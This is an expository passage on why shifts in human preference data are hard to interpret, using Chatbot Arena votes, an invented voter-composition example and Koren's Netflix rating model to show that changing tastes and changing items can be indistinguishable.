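The drift does not appear in the website's overall figures. Chen estimates that the average model on the site improved enough to score 78% against the 2023 average, but the overall share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it began because harsher judgements roughly offset the improvement.

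The winning share can stay steady even when relative preferences change. If some voters came to prefer brief answers while as many others came to prefer long ones, the changes could cancel out. The rising share of "both are bad" votes may also have causes other than higher standards, because the voters and their questions can change even when the models stay the same. Harder questions, for example, would lead to more bad answers.

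### Changes that coincide

A change in who answers can look exactly like a change in people's preferences. In an invented example, programmers pick the brief answer 80% of the time and students pick it 40% of the time. If programmers cast 80% of the votes in January and 20% in December, and students cast the rest, the share of brief answers falls from 72% to 48%. The fitted reward gap falls from 0.94 to −0.08, although nobody's preference has changed.

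Analysts can rule out some causes by holding part of the situation constant. Koren looked separately at long-standing Netflix customers, and Chen kept only unchanged models. But those customers still got new films and a new interface, and the voters on Chatbot Arena could still change.

A recommender's influence on its users is especially hard to remove from these records. Koren cites a report that Netflix's recommendations led to 60% of its rentals. When the match between users and films improves, the recommender may have learned people's tastes, or people may have come to like what it offered them. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

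Even perfect predictions would leave some of this ambiguity. Koren assumes that films' traits are fixed and that users' tastes change. Suppose all users' tastes change in the same way, so that $p_u(t) = M_t\,p_u$ for some matrix $M_t$. Then

$$q_i^\top (M_t\,p_u) = (M_t^\top q_i)^\top p_u$$

so a model in which tastes stay fixed and films change predicts exactly the same ratings. If everyone gradually stops laughing at old comedies, we can say that people's sense of humour has changed or that the films have become less funny. Both descriptions lead to the same recommendations today, but they disagree about whether anyone's preferences have changed, and no true reward is available to settle the question.
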